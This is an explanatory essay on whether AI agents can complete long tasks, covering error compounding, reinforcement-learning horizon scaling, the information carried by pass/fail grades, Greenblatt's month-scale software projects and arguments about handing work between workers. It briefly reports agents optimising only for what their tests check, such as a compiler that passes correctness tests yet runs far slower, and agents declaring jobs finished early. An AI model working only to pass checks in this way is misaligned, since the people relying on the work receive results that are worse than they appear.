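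In these cases a better model exists and the data contain enough information to find it, but scoring each token separately can keep training from finding it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training objective that adds up separate scores for each token can produce an error that grows at least in proportion to H. A method that compares whole texts avoids this, but it requires optimisation that is impractical for large models. They also show that, for a simplified class of language models, no fast algorithm can do much better than next-token training if a standard assumption from cryptography holds.

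These are worst cases, and nobody has measured how close real language models come to them. Larger models with longer contexts can represent human writing more accurately, so there is less error to multiply over a long task. The theory allows errors to build up over long tasks but doesn't show that they must. Under the theory, the outcome depends on how closely a model can match the human writing it imitates.

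### When the first step needs the whole plan

All of these arguments start from a model that predicts most steps well. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe a task where next-token training never produces such a model. They attribute this to teacher forcing, the standard practice of showing a model the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict the next one.

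In this example, five separate railway lines run out from a central station. The model receives a jumbled list of the connections between neighbouring stations, along with the names of the central station and the last station on one of the lines, and must write out the route between those two. Only the first stop is difficult, because the model must find out which line leads to the destination. After that, each stop has just one onward connection. The easy way to solve the problem is to trace the line back from the destination to the centre.

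During training, the model is given the correct previous stop when it predicts each stop after the first. It can therefore get these later stops right by looking up the next connection in the list, without using the destination. Once it has learned this shortcut, the later stops provide no further training signal. Only the first stop could then train it to trace the line backwards, and a single right-or-wrong answer carries almost no information about the chain of look-ups required.

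Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 such puzzles, including GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models fitted the training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, they did about as well as guessing a line at random, so with five lines they were right roughly one time in five. When the researchers supplied a wrong first stop, the models followed that line to its end almost every time, which confirmed that they had learned the shortcut.

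The models were capable of the task, since even those trained from scratch could learn to give the same route in reverse. In another variant, the researchers hid the correct earlier stops during training, so the model had to predict the whole route at once. Most models then couldn't fit even the training puzzles, but on some of the easier puzzles, models learned to find the route, starting with the stops nearest the destination.

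This problem differs from a shortage of long examples because the shortcut works on every puzzle, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with stories, where an author may choose an early conflict because of how it will be resolved. Research papers have the same structure. The question on the first page makes sense because of a result the team obtained months later, and a model given the question and the method can often predict the next sentence without learning how to choose a good question.

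Real text is easier to learn from than the railway puzzle in one way, because writers often state a plan before they carry it out. Theoretical work that Bachmann and Nagarajan cite shows that models trained on next-token prediction can learn some otherwise unlearnable problems when the intermediate reasoning comes before the answer. A model that reasons in writing can trace the line backwards before naming the first stop. Outcome-based reinforcement learning also doesn't reveal the correct first stop in advance, and a model that guesses right one time in five gets plenty of rewards to learn from.

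There is also evidence that ordinary language models do some planning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. They found that the model represented words that could end the second line before it began writing that line. When they suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line that ended with a different rhyme. Next-token training evidently did not prevent it from looking ahead. But the rhyme was only a few words away, and a project may depend on a choice whose consequences appear weeks later.

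Developers have also tried training models to predict more than one token ahead. In 2024, a team at Meta trained models to predict the next four tokens. Its 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on a standard programming test than a comparable next-token model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained to predict the next two tokens. These methods weaken the shortcut over a few tokens, but they don't make a model choose its first step based on how a month-long task will end.

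### An experiment that would decide the point

METR's data contain each task at only one length, so they can't show how an agent's chance of failure changes during a task. Zhao proposes cutting a single long task into nested pieces, such as the first hour, the first two hours and the first four. The same agent would attempt each piece many times. Combined with the rewritten histories of Sinha and colleagues, these trials could separate the explanations that can't be told apart using existing data.

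The task could be a software project that takes a skilled programmer 32 hours, with an automatic check after each stage. Suppose an agent passes the one-hour check 80% of the time. If it fails at a constant rate and can't recover, it should pass 64% of the time at two hours, 41% at four and 17% at eight. Lower pass rates would mean the failure rate rises, and higher ones would mean it falls. Because all the stages come from one project, a changing mixture of easy and hard projects couldn't produce the pattern, but the researchers would still have to check that the later hours aren't harder in themselves.

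To check this, they would start some attempts at the fourth hour of the project from a person's correct work, some from the agent's own work, and some from correct work with one deliberate mistake. If the agent does as badly after the person's work as after its own, the later part of the project is hard in itself. If it does well after the person's work but badly after its own, its earlier errors are causing later ones. If it finds and repairs the deliberate mistake, LeCun's assumption that errors are fatal is wrong for that agent. In other attempts, they would give the agent a good plan at the start. A large improvement would suggest the problem Bachmann and Nagarajan describe, in which the agent carries out steps well but chooses the first ones badly.

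The experiment would need models of several sizes, with two versions of each: one trained only to predict text, and one also trained with reinforcement learning. If the text-only models got better at repairing mistakes as their size increased, prediction alone would be enough to stop errors from building up. If only the models with reinforcement learning improved, long tasks would depend on training beyond text prediction.

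## How much more training a longer task needs

If long tasks depend on training beyond text prediction, developers need to know how much they require. On the simplest reading of Cotra's effective horizon length, the training required grows in proportion to the task's length, so a task a hundred times longer takes a hundred times as much experience to learn. That rule produced the factor of 600,000 between the one-second and month-long examples. The rule is an assumption about how training works, and researchers have since tested parts of it.

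### A horizon that researchers could set

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, used a task so simple that they could change the horizon and leave everything else alone. At each step, a small neural network sees a random handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and names it. It immediately gets a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The obvious way to train it is to credit each reward to the label that earned it. Hilton and colleagues instead made the training algorithm spread each reward over earlier labels too, with a weight that shrinks by a factor γ for every step back:

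γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

When the horizon h is 1 step, γ is zero and each label gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, the longest horizon tested, γ is 0.992, and each label also gets credit or blame for hundreds of later digits it did not affect. It takes longer to find out which labels were right, even though the images are no harder to recognise.

The unrelated rewards add noise to the gradient, the estimate of how training should change the network. Suppose each reward has a variance of v. The rewards are independent, so the variances add up:

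v × (γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = v × (h + 1/h − 2) / 4

This is zero at h = 1, about 2v at h = 10 and about 25v at h = 100, so over long horizons it grows in proportion to h. The gradient's total variance is therefore the sum of a part from the task itself, which doesn't depend on h, and a part from imperfect credit assignment, which follows the formula. Averaging over c times as many samples cancels out a c-fold increase in variance, so the number of samples needed should also be a fixed part plus a part proportional to h.

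To check this, Hilton and colleagues counted the samples that networks of different sizes needed to reach 99% accuracy on the training images. The counts followed the predicted pattern closely, though less so for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the networks even needed fewer samples as h increased, which the researchers attributed to badly chosen training settings.

The fixed part can make a big difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task needs 1,000 + h samples:

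| Horizon h | Samples needed | Samples if the need at h = 10 grew in proportion to h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 101,000 |
| 100,000 | 101,000 | 10,100,000 |

Making the horizon a hundred times longer at first only doubles the training needed. Making it another hundred times longer multiplies the training by about 50, and after that the part that doesn't depend on the horizon hardly matters.

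The same reasoning applies to the step from one-second to month-long examples. If the fixed part is equivalent to 1,000 seconds of horizon, the factor falls from 600,000 to about 600. If it is equivalent to 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours, the factor is 7. Nobody has measured the fixed part for tasks resembling office work, and Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether it ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

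The digit experiment also leaves out most of what makes long tasks hard. The digits are independent, so a wrong label never leads to a worse situation later. The network doesn't have to explore, because it gets a reward at every step and will sometimes guess right by chance. A project may get only one grade after thousands of decisions, and early decisions determine which later ones come up. Cotra meant her effective horizon length to include sparse and noisy rewards as well as delay. The experiment isolates delay, so it lowers the estimate for delay but provides no evidence about sparse or noisy rewards.

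To use its compute efficiently, a network needs about 2,000 times as much training on the video game Dota 2 as a network of the same size needs on a digit-recognition task with a horizon of one step. Hilton and colleagues suspect that a longer horizon "in a more general sense" explains much of this, although the two tasks differ in many other ways. They also speculate that the horizon changes during training. A beginner at Dota can learn from feedback that arrives within seconds, such as losing a fight, but a strong player has to learn from mistakes whose effects show up much later. If so, no single multiplier applies throughout training.

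### Which horizon a real task has

The researchers chose h in the digit experiment, but nobody chooses it for a real job. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of research done at Epoch AI, reviews the evidence that a task's horizon predicts the compute needed to learn it. If the hypothesis is taken literally, running a company has a horizon up to 100 million times longer than balancing a pole on one's hand, because the pole falls within a second and a business decision can take years to show results.

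According to the review, this is a large overestimate. Someone learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback within days or weeks, for example when a new employee misses a deadline or a customer complains about a price. A model could likewise do most of its training on short tasks and need only a little data from the long one. But nobody knows how to divide a job like this into its shorter feedback loops, or how much each matters.

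Measuring the horizon by experiment is hard too. A researcher would have to train models of many sizes on the task, with well-chosen settings for each, and measure how the data requirement grows. Leading laboratories have made mistakes in such measurements even for ordinary text, where they have the most experience. The review reaches what it calls a weak conclusion, that the hypothesis may be roughly true for models trained directly on a long task but is not much use for forecasting. It suggests keeping Cotra's wide range of horizons but leaning towards the shorter ones, because developers have so far often turned long tasks into shorter learning problems.

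It also proposes splitting training into phases and estimating the compute for each. Pretraining would have a horizon of one token, and later reinforcement learning would have a longer one. The multiplier for long tasks would then apply only to the last phases.

### The same rules with more moves

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to how developers train agents. Their tasks had the same rules and required the same reasoning, but differed in the number of actions needed to succeed. In Sudoku, for example, a grid with more empty cells takes more moves. They also used a simulated shopping website and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars aside to let one out. According to the research index labindex, they worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and checked their findings on a 4-billion-parameter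 model and on the commercial models GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

Making tasks longer was enough on its own to make training unstable, and in some cases performance collapsed. Kim and colleagues attribute this to difficulties with exploration, since a model rarely finds a complete solution by chance, and with credit assignment. In the digit experiment, a longer horizon only required more samples. But if training collapses, running it for longer doesn't help, so the extra training that method needs for a longer task can't be expressed as a multiplier.

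*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers two ways to shorten the horizon. One lets the model take larger actions that combine several steps, and the other breaks the goal into subgoals. Both made training more stable and improved the results. For long tasks, the proportional rule can therefore underestimate the training needed when the model trains on the task directly, and overestimate it when the task is shortened first. These methods are easier to apply to a puzzle than to a job, because somebody has to know which steps belong together.

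*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) continues this work with Sudoku puzzles that need at least 5, 10 or 15 moves. It measures how small changes to the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model affect its success rate, which is close to the comparison in Cotra's definition of effective horizon length. The feedback became sparser as the puzzles got longer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the 15-move puzzles also taught the model to take more and more unnecessary turns.

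Training can go wrong in a similar way when developers allow an agent too many turns. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) varied the maximum number of turns per attempt in two sets of tasks. In AppWorld, an agent does things like coordinate a simulated mail program with a payment app, and BFCL tests whether it can call the right software functions over several turns. On AppWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model did much better with a limit of 30 turns than with 10, but raising the limit from 30 to 60 brought no gain.

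They then compared fixed limits with limits that change during training. Their own method looks at the lengths of the model's recent successes and aims for a limit ten turns above the length that covers 90% of them. The table gives average success rates in percent:

| Turn limit during training | AppWorld, 7B model | BFCL, 7B model | AppWorld, 14B model | BFCL, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 throughout | 21.5 | 66.9 | 56.6 | 68.8 |
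| 50 throughout | 31.1 | 60.4 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| Rising steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| Set from the model's own successes | 39.5 | 71.6 | 77.9 | 73.6 |

On BFCL, the 7-billion-parameter model's training became unstable with a limit of 50. Raising the limit gradually isn't always enough either. When the limit was raised in stages from 15 to 50, that model scored only 55.8%, lower than with either fixed limit.

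The experiment shows that the amount of training needed depends on how the developer manages the length of attempts, as well as on the task. It doesn't show that long tasks stop needing more training beyond 30 turns, because most AppWorld tasks don't need 60 turns. The turn limit also differs from Cotra's horizon. The limit sets how long an agent may try, whereas the horizon depends on how long the task takes to give useful feedback.

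*Long-MDR* (2026) reports the same for agents that search the web and gather evidence. A model allowed 75 turns from the start of training did no better early on than one limited to 25, and then got worse. Once an untrained agent has lost track of the task, its remaining turns add many bad actions to the training data. Starting with a lower limit avoids those extra turns.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, states that gradient variance "does not obey a universal horizon-only multiplier". The variance also depends on how the model's actions relate to one another, which situations the attempts pass through, and the reward the algorithm predicted in each situation. So how long a task takes isn't enough to determine how much training it needs.

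### How much a grade can teach

Some of the cost of long tasks doesn't depend on the details of the algorithm, because a pass or fail contains very little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, one grade carries on average

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

| Success rate | Information per grade (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

A model that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from another failure. If it succeeds 1% of the time, each success provides 6.6 bits of information, but getting one takes a hundred attempts on average. Developers therefore look for tasks of medium difficulty. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), for example, picks Sudoku puzzles according to the model's current success rate and skips those the model always or never solves.

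A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information whether the attempt took a minute or a month, so the information per token shrinks as attempts get longer. If a month-long project has a record of a million tokens, its grade provides at most a millionth of a bit per token.

Text provides far more signal. The Chinchilla model's reducible loss was 0.247 nats, or 0.36 bits, per token. Over a million tokens, that is about 360,000 bits of error that a better model could remove. But most of it has nothing to do with running projects, and one bit about whether a project worked may be as useful as many bits about street names.

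Whether one bit per attempt is enough depends on how much a pretrained model still has to learn. The next table gives the minimum amount of practice on million-token projects that would supply a given amount of information through pass/fail grades alone:

| Information still needed | Practice at 50% success (tokens) | Practice at 1% success (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | 10 billion | 120 billion |
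| 1 million bits | 1 trillion | 12 trillion |
| 1 billion bits | 1,000 trillion | 12,000 trillion |

A million bits is 125 kilobytes, about the size of a 20,000-word text file. If a model lacked only a million bits, the practice would take no more tokens than a pretraining set of 15 trillion. A billion bits would take at least 67 times as many tokens as that set. Real algorithms extract only some of the information in each grade, so they need more tokens than these estimates.

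Nobody knows how much information the skill requires. People learn to run month-long projects from far fewer than 10,000 of them, but they learn much more from each one than whether it succeeded, such as which supplier was late and why the client was unhappy. An agent's attempts also contain error messages and test results, but an algorithm that uses only the final grade doesn't train the model to predict or explain them.

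### Ord's estimate of how reinforcement learning scales

In October 2025, Ord argued that reinforcement learning for language models scales "surprisingly poorly". He estimated that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as next-token prediction. His main evidence was the performance curves that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

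The curves show accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. The o3 curve roughly fits this estimate, since 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%.

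Ord then estimated how much more compute an improvement like those between successive GPT models would take. Each GPT model had used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier estimates suggested that a model could get a similar benefit from about 1,000 times as much compute when answering. Reinforcement learning seemed to need twice as many tenfold increases, six rather than three, which is a factor of a million.

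Ord thought reinforcement learning had seemed to improve models for little extra compute because developers began by using so little of it. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the pretraining compute increases total training compute by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected that other companies might manage one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 without adding much to total compute, and that further progress would then have to come mostly from letting models think for longer.

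The estimate is rough because Ord read it off one company's charts of results on a single mathematics competition, and the company had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. The estimate also describes the methods of the time. Faster progress in algorithms made Cotra's forecast inaccurate, and a better training method could make this estimate inaccurate too.

Some readers disputed another of Ord's claims, that pretraining had also stalled. One pointed out that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on the software test SWE-bench. Another quoted Vladimir Nesov, who had argued that GPT-4.5 used only about three times as much compute as the models people compared it with, too small an increase to judge what a further increase of 120 times or more would do. Ord replied that the step to GPT-4 had made a much bigger difference, and that a falling loss can be misleading.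 For example, if the only new text were nursery rhymes, a model would keep improving only at predicting nursery rhymes.

His argument is also weaker for long tasks than for competition problems. He attributes most of the gain from reinforcement learning to longer reasoning. In one of his examples, a reasoning model makes productive use of about 30 times as many tokens as the base model it came from. Keeping up useful work over that many more tokens is a large part of what a long task requires, whereas on a maths problem it may seem only to use more compute to reach the same answer. Accuracy on single problems may also understate the benefit, because a small improvement at each step can let a model complete tasks many times longer.

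Hilton and colleagues found that the best model size grows with the compute budget at a similar rate in reinforcement learning and in next-token prediction. This contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning scales badly everywhere. The amount of training needed at a given model size varied by orders of magnitude between tasks, so reinforcement learning could need much more compute than next-token prediction without the gap widening as models grow.

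Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on the games Starpilot and Craftax and used small runs to predict the results of runs up to 100 times larger. They rated the agents by having each pair play the same levels and counting how often each scored higher. The ratings rose steadily with compute. On the usual Elo scale, each tenfold increase produced an agent that beat the previous one about four times in five. Following the predictions also gave them the best result yet on Craftax.

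This shows that returns to reinforcement learning can be predictable over a wide range. It doesn't refute Ord, who also expected a steady gain from each tenfold increase in compute but objected to how much compute that requires. Zheng and colleagues argue that such laws won't exist for every environment, because in Craftax the best model size sometimes shrank as compute grew. Their agents learned from scratch, unlike language models. Scaling studies of reinforcement learning for language models exist, but Zheng and colleagues say they track quantities such as the pass rate on one dataset, which don't show how the amount of training needed changes with the length of a task.

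### What finer grades and transfer change

The one-bit limit applies to a single pass-or-fail result. A project with 100 separate checks could provide up to 100 bits, though usually less, because a model that passes one check will probably pass the next. Intermediate checks also improve credit assignment by narrowing down where something went wrong. Developers can write these checks in advance for a software project, but in research it is often unclear until the end whether an intermediate result was a step forward.

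When there are no checks, a learned grader can estimate how well an attempt is going. Suppose an agent starts a task with a 30% chance of success. It finds the right file, which raises its chance to 60%, then makes a bad edit that lowers it to 10%, and finally fails. An algorithm that uses only the result and the starting chance gives every action the same score of −0.3. Scoring actions by the change in the grader's estimate gives the search +0.3, the edit −0.5 and the remaining steps together −0.1. The total is still −0.3, but the search gets credit and the edit gets most of the blame.

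*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) attributes much of the instability in training agents on long tasks to the lack of estimates of the chance of success at each step. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares every action in an attempt with the same average reward, even though a good or bad search can sharply change the chance of success. Rare actions, such as meaningless repeated tokens, add noise because they can produce very large updates.

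A learned grader trained to estimate success only from the final grades of earlier attempts reuses the few bits in those grades, though it may use them more efficiently. A language model acting as a grader can also use information from pretraining about what makes software good or an experiment sound. The agent may learn to exploit the grader's errors, so developers still need some real outcomes to check the grader against.

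Transfer from short tasks reduces the number of long attempts a model needs. Kim and colleagues found that models trained with shorter horizons did better on longer versions of the same tasks, which they had not practised. The curriculum in *h1* produced a similar improvement on longer chains of sums. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under some assumptions, a program trained to reach nearby goals can reach arbitrarily distant ones, provided it chooses the same actions for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way there.

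Some skills seem to need longer practice, though. *From Player to Master* (2026) trained models to keep notes while playing a series of games, so they could improve from one game to the next. Training over five turns worked better than training over two, and the advantage grew as more games went by. The longer training apparently taught the models to keep a hypothesis and revise it when new evidence contradicted it, which a model has little opportunity to practise in two turns. Month-long projects depend heavily on this kind of skill, so transfer may save less training for them than for puzzles.

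### Measuring the multiplier

To find out how much more training longer tasks need, researchers would have to train copies of one pretrained model on the same kind of task, each at a different length, and record the compute each copy needs to reach the same success rate. The puzzles that Kim and colleagues used have the right structure, but a Sudoku grid has only 81 cells, which limits how long the task can be. Software projects with automatic checks could range from an hour to several weeks of work.

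Three invented sets of results show what the researchers would look for. In each, the training for a one-hour task costs 1 unit:

| How the cost grows | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Fixed part worth 20 hours, plus a proportional part | 1 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| With length to the power 1.5 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |

Measuring the training needed at only two task lengths would not show how it grows with length. If a 10-hour task needs 1.4 units, a large part of that could be fixed, and the total would eventually grow in proportion to length, reaching 5.7 units at 100 hours. The total could also grow slowly at every length, reaching about 2 units at 100 hours. The difference between the two estimates grows as tasks get longer.

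The researchers would need to test several model sizes, because the fixed part in the digit experiment depended on the network's size and the target accuracy. They should also record how reliable each step becomes. Longer tasks require a lower error rate per step, so some of the extra training would go toward reliability rather than credit assignment.

Researchers would then have to run each series separately with final grades only, with checks along the way, with a learned grader, and after thorough practice on shorter tasks. The amount of training needed after practice on shorter tasks matters most for forecasts, because no developer would train a model on month-long projects before it could do an afternoon's work.

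## Whether long tasks can be done as a series of short ones

If a model could do a month's work in hour-long pieces, each starting from notes left by the previous one, developers would hardly need month-long training examples. The model would have to learn to do an hour's work, choose the next piece, and write and use notes. A trainer could grade most of these skills within hours. In Cotra's formula, reducing the effective horizon from a working month to one hour cuts training compute by a factor of 167.

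The notes have to contain whatever the later pieces need, though. The engineer's project failed in November because of a supplier she had already doubted in March. If a new worker had taken over every hour, the one in March would have had to realise that the doubt was worth writing down, and the one in November would have had to find it among thousands of other notes. Handovers also take time. If each worker spends 20 minutes of the hour reading notes and 10 minutes writing them, a 167-hour project takes 334 hours. A fast, cheap model can easily make up for the extra hours, but not for information missing from the notes.

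### What Greenblatt's agents built

In early 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave AI agents some projects far longer than anything in METR's tests. He describes the results in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). He wrote a scaffold, a program that splits a project into pieces and hands them to copies of a model. He also spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, measures of success and tools, much of which he could reuse.

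| Task | Result, by Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Two software projects that would take one person 3 to 30 years | 3 to 12 months of useful work |
| Improving something in AI research that people had already optimised well | A few days to a little over a week of progress |
| Small, fairly routine AI safety projects | Pieces that would take a person a day to a few weeks |

One of the two software projects had beaten, or come close to beating, a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other looked impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. Three to 12 months of work is somewhere between 1% and a third of the full size of the projects.

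These are one researcher's estimates. Greenblatt did not say what the two projects were, so outsiders can't check how long a person would have needed. Someone who cared more about code quality might also count the same output as fewer months of work.

From this and other demonstrations, Greenblatt guessed that on 1 March 2026 the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. He assumed a budget similar to the cost of a person doing the work. This horizon is about 20 times as long as the one on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be only four times as long. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, and 20 times that is six working weeks, which is within his range. Greenblatt thought the 90% horizon was much shorter.

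### Working against tests

Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write its own tests and then work for a very long time on passing them. Suppose the project is a program that converts documents from one format to another. The agent collects 1,000 sample documents and finds that its program converts 600 of them correctly. It repairs one cause of failure, runs the tests again and gets 640. If the next change breaks something, the count drops and the agent undoes the change. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project.

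The tests also provide much of the information an agent would otherwise need from the notes. An agent that takes over at this point doesn't need to know what happened in the previous three weeks, because it can see from the 360 failing documents what remains to be done. Tests can be wrong too, so Greenblatt suggests having several models write them independently or having the agent improve them as it goes.

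When a result is easy to check, developers can use the check as a reward during training, and the agent can use it while working. Greenblatt thinks the second use matters more. In his experience, agents do much worse when only the developers can check the result, for example against a hidden answer, than when the agents can check it themselves. He sees a much smaller further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Hidden answers work well as rewards for reinforcement learning, so if he is right, training on gradable tasks explains only part of the success on huge software projects.

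Other software projects of 2026 had similar advantages. In July, one engineer supervised about 50 workflows that ported Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. Nobody could carefully read nearly 49,000 lines a day, so the engineer must have relied heavily on automatic checks. A port is also unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

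Agents can neglect anything the tests leave out. Greenblatt cites a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. One reader of his post objected that the compiler handled only the easier parts of the job and was more than 100,000 times slower than an ordinary one. Testing whether the output is correct doesn't reveal that kind of failure. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, thinks the key skill in using them is giving confident instructions and then confidently verifying the changes.

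### Where the agents fell short

Greenblatt's agents often chose the wrong thing to work on next, and they tended to treat a job as finished before trying any difficult improvements. He had to remind them of their priorities, tell them to keep going and ask them to clean up their code, which his instructions already covered. The code was still poor, though he later found methods that he thought would have made most of it acceptable.

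He expected 15 minutes of human advice per day to help a great deal, because many of the mistakes were obvious even to someone who knew little about the project. If so, the agents made those mistakes through poor judgement, not because they lacked weeks of accumulated knowledge.

On the AI research task, the agents had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and much of it waiting for experiments to finish. Results were easy to check here too, but the agents made days of progress instead of months. This is only one task, and people had already optimised it, but it suggests that being able to test ideas easily doesn't make up for a lack of good ones.

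In the safety projects, Greenblatt partly made up for the agents' poor judgement by having them do far more work than a sensible researcher would, much of it of little value. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact had less success with a system it built to speed up its own research. *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) reports that the system did not help the researchers much, although its failures were useful to study.

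Greenblatt thinks AI judgement is improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to work as an agent. He suspects judgement comes mainly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and transfers poorly between fields. He estimates that pretraining is progressing at perhaps a half or a third of the pace of AI overall. If he is right, judgement still depends mostly on text prediction in every field where developers can't easily grade attempts.

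### What a relay of newcomers could do

One commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that the agents had a horizon of months. The commenter proposed instead measuring the shortest time limit per person that would still let a large supply of people do the project by taking turns.

People working a few days each, one after another, could probably rebuild an existing program. Each newcomer would pick a failing test, look at how the original program behaves in that case, write the missing part and run the other tests to make sure nothing broke. The commenter expected them to make a huge number of mistakes wherever there were no tests and to write code that was hard to maintain, which is roughly what the agents did. The search for security flaws can also be split up, because different people can look in different places and then follow up the best leads.

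By this measure, the agents' horizon might be a few days or a week. The commenter concluded that the agents did well on the huge projects mainly because the work was easy to divide and delegate, and less because developers could train on such tasks. If so, agents should do less well on work that is hard to hand to newcomers, even with more reinforcement learning.

Greenblatt mostly agreed, and thought a horizon of a few days was reasonably likely on the new measure. He proposed a version in which each person works for one week and the whole team may use about 100 times the normal hours. Without some limit on total hours, a team could succeed by trying almost everything. For a project of one working month, this limit allows 16,700 hours, or around 420 people working one week each.

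But he thought a short horizon on this measure could matter more than the same horizon on METR's. An AI that could match a relay of people who each work for a week might speed up AI research considerably. He also thought models might soon be better than people at work split among a series of workers. They can read a long summary in seconds, and he already found them extremely good at picking up a complicated situation if somebody had written it down clearly.

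The commenter replied that such an AI would learn little on the job and do well mainly in areas close to its training, so people would have to stay closely involved for longer.

In METR's 2025 study, contractors new to a program took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers to fix the same problems. When a long task is passed from one worker to the next, each handover adds some of that extra time.

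### Understanding that builds up over weeks

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that some work can't be handed over this way. He was discussing Thane Ruthenis's pessimistic forecast with Ruthenis and Kokotajlo. In his example, an employer takes Alice off a long task partway through and replaces her with Bob, an intelligent generalist. On some tasks, Bob can carry on smoothly after a short talk with Alice and a look at her notes. Byrnes expected future language models to manage such tasks.

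Setting up a company or designing a large system is different, because Alice learns over months who is responsible for what and which parts of the software depend on each other. These facts make sense only in connection with one another, and none of them is on the internet. A model has to hold them all in its context, and Byrnes expected models to do worse as tasks involved more of them. He thought models were better than people at absorbing such details within minutes, but that people could keep getting better at it for months.

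Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that notes can't solve this. Suppose developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't build on the subject or answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A student's brain changes as she learns each idea, so a page that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fifth. The model's parameters stay fixed, and for every token it writes, it processes the textbooks through the same limited number of layers, or stages of computation. Its notes are just more text that it can't understand.

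A commenter replied that written notes remove this limit, because once the model has written down an explanation, later computation can start from it. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that suit it, and to try another when one doesn't help. The commenter admitted that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, so the model's own would be no easier to understand. He said nobody had run the experiment.

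Greenblatt's results don't contradict Byrnes, who expects models to do well when they can combine things they already know. Byrnes writes that somebody who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. The disagreement is about how much ordinary work resembles learning linear algebra from nothing. The commenter thought even AI research might need little of that kind of learning, since many easy improvements remain that rely on well-developed fields. Another reader pointed out that ten years earlier, the same argument might have seemed to rule out eight-hour tasks, which also involve learning one's way around unfamiliar code.

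Ruthenis added that a task may be easy to divide in hindsight even if the worker couldn't see how to divide it beforehand. At every step, the worker has to decide what to keep and what to discard, and that can require the same understanding that dividing the task was supposed to make unnecessary. He expected training on agent tasks to produce models with a fixed horizon, and each extension of that horizon to need steeply growing amounts of compute, which would be a stall. Kokotajlo expected practice in many varied environments to teach a general ability to stay on track.

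### Why the achievable length might have no limit

Kokotajlo had made a related argument in a comment on METR's first time horizon results. He considered an AI that almost never fails at tasks that take a professional ten years. He found it hard to believe that this AI would fail at tasks that take 160 years, and that developers would need four more doublings at the usual pace before it could do them. He argued that at some point, the skills that are enough for ten-year tasks should be enough for tasks of any length.

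Greenblatt gives error recovery as the reason. Suppose an agent adds two faults to a program every hour, and each hour it also finds and repairs a tenth of the faults present. At first the faults pile up. Once there are 20, the agent repairs two an hour, as many as it adds, and the number stops growing. Now suppose it also adds one fault every 50 hours that no test can reveal:

| Hours worked | Faults the tests can reveal | Hidden faults |
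|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 200 |

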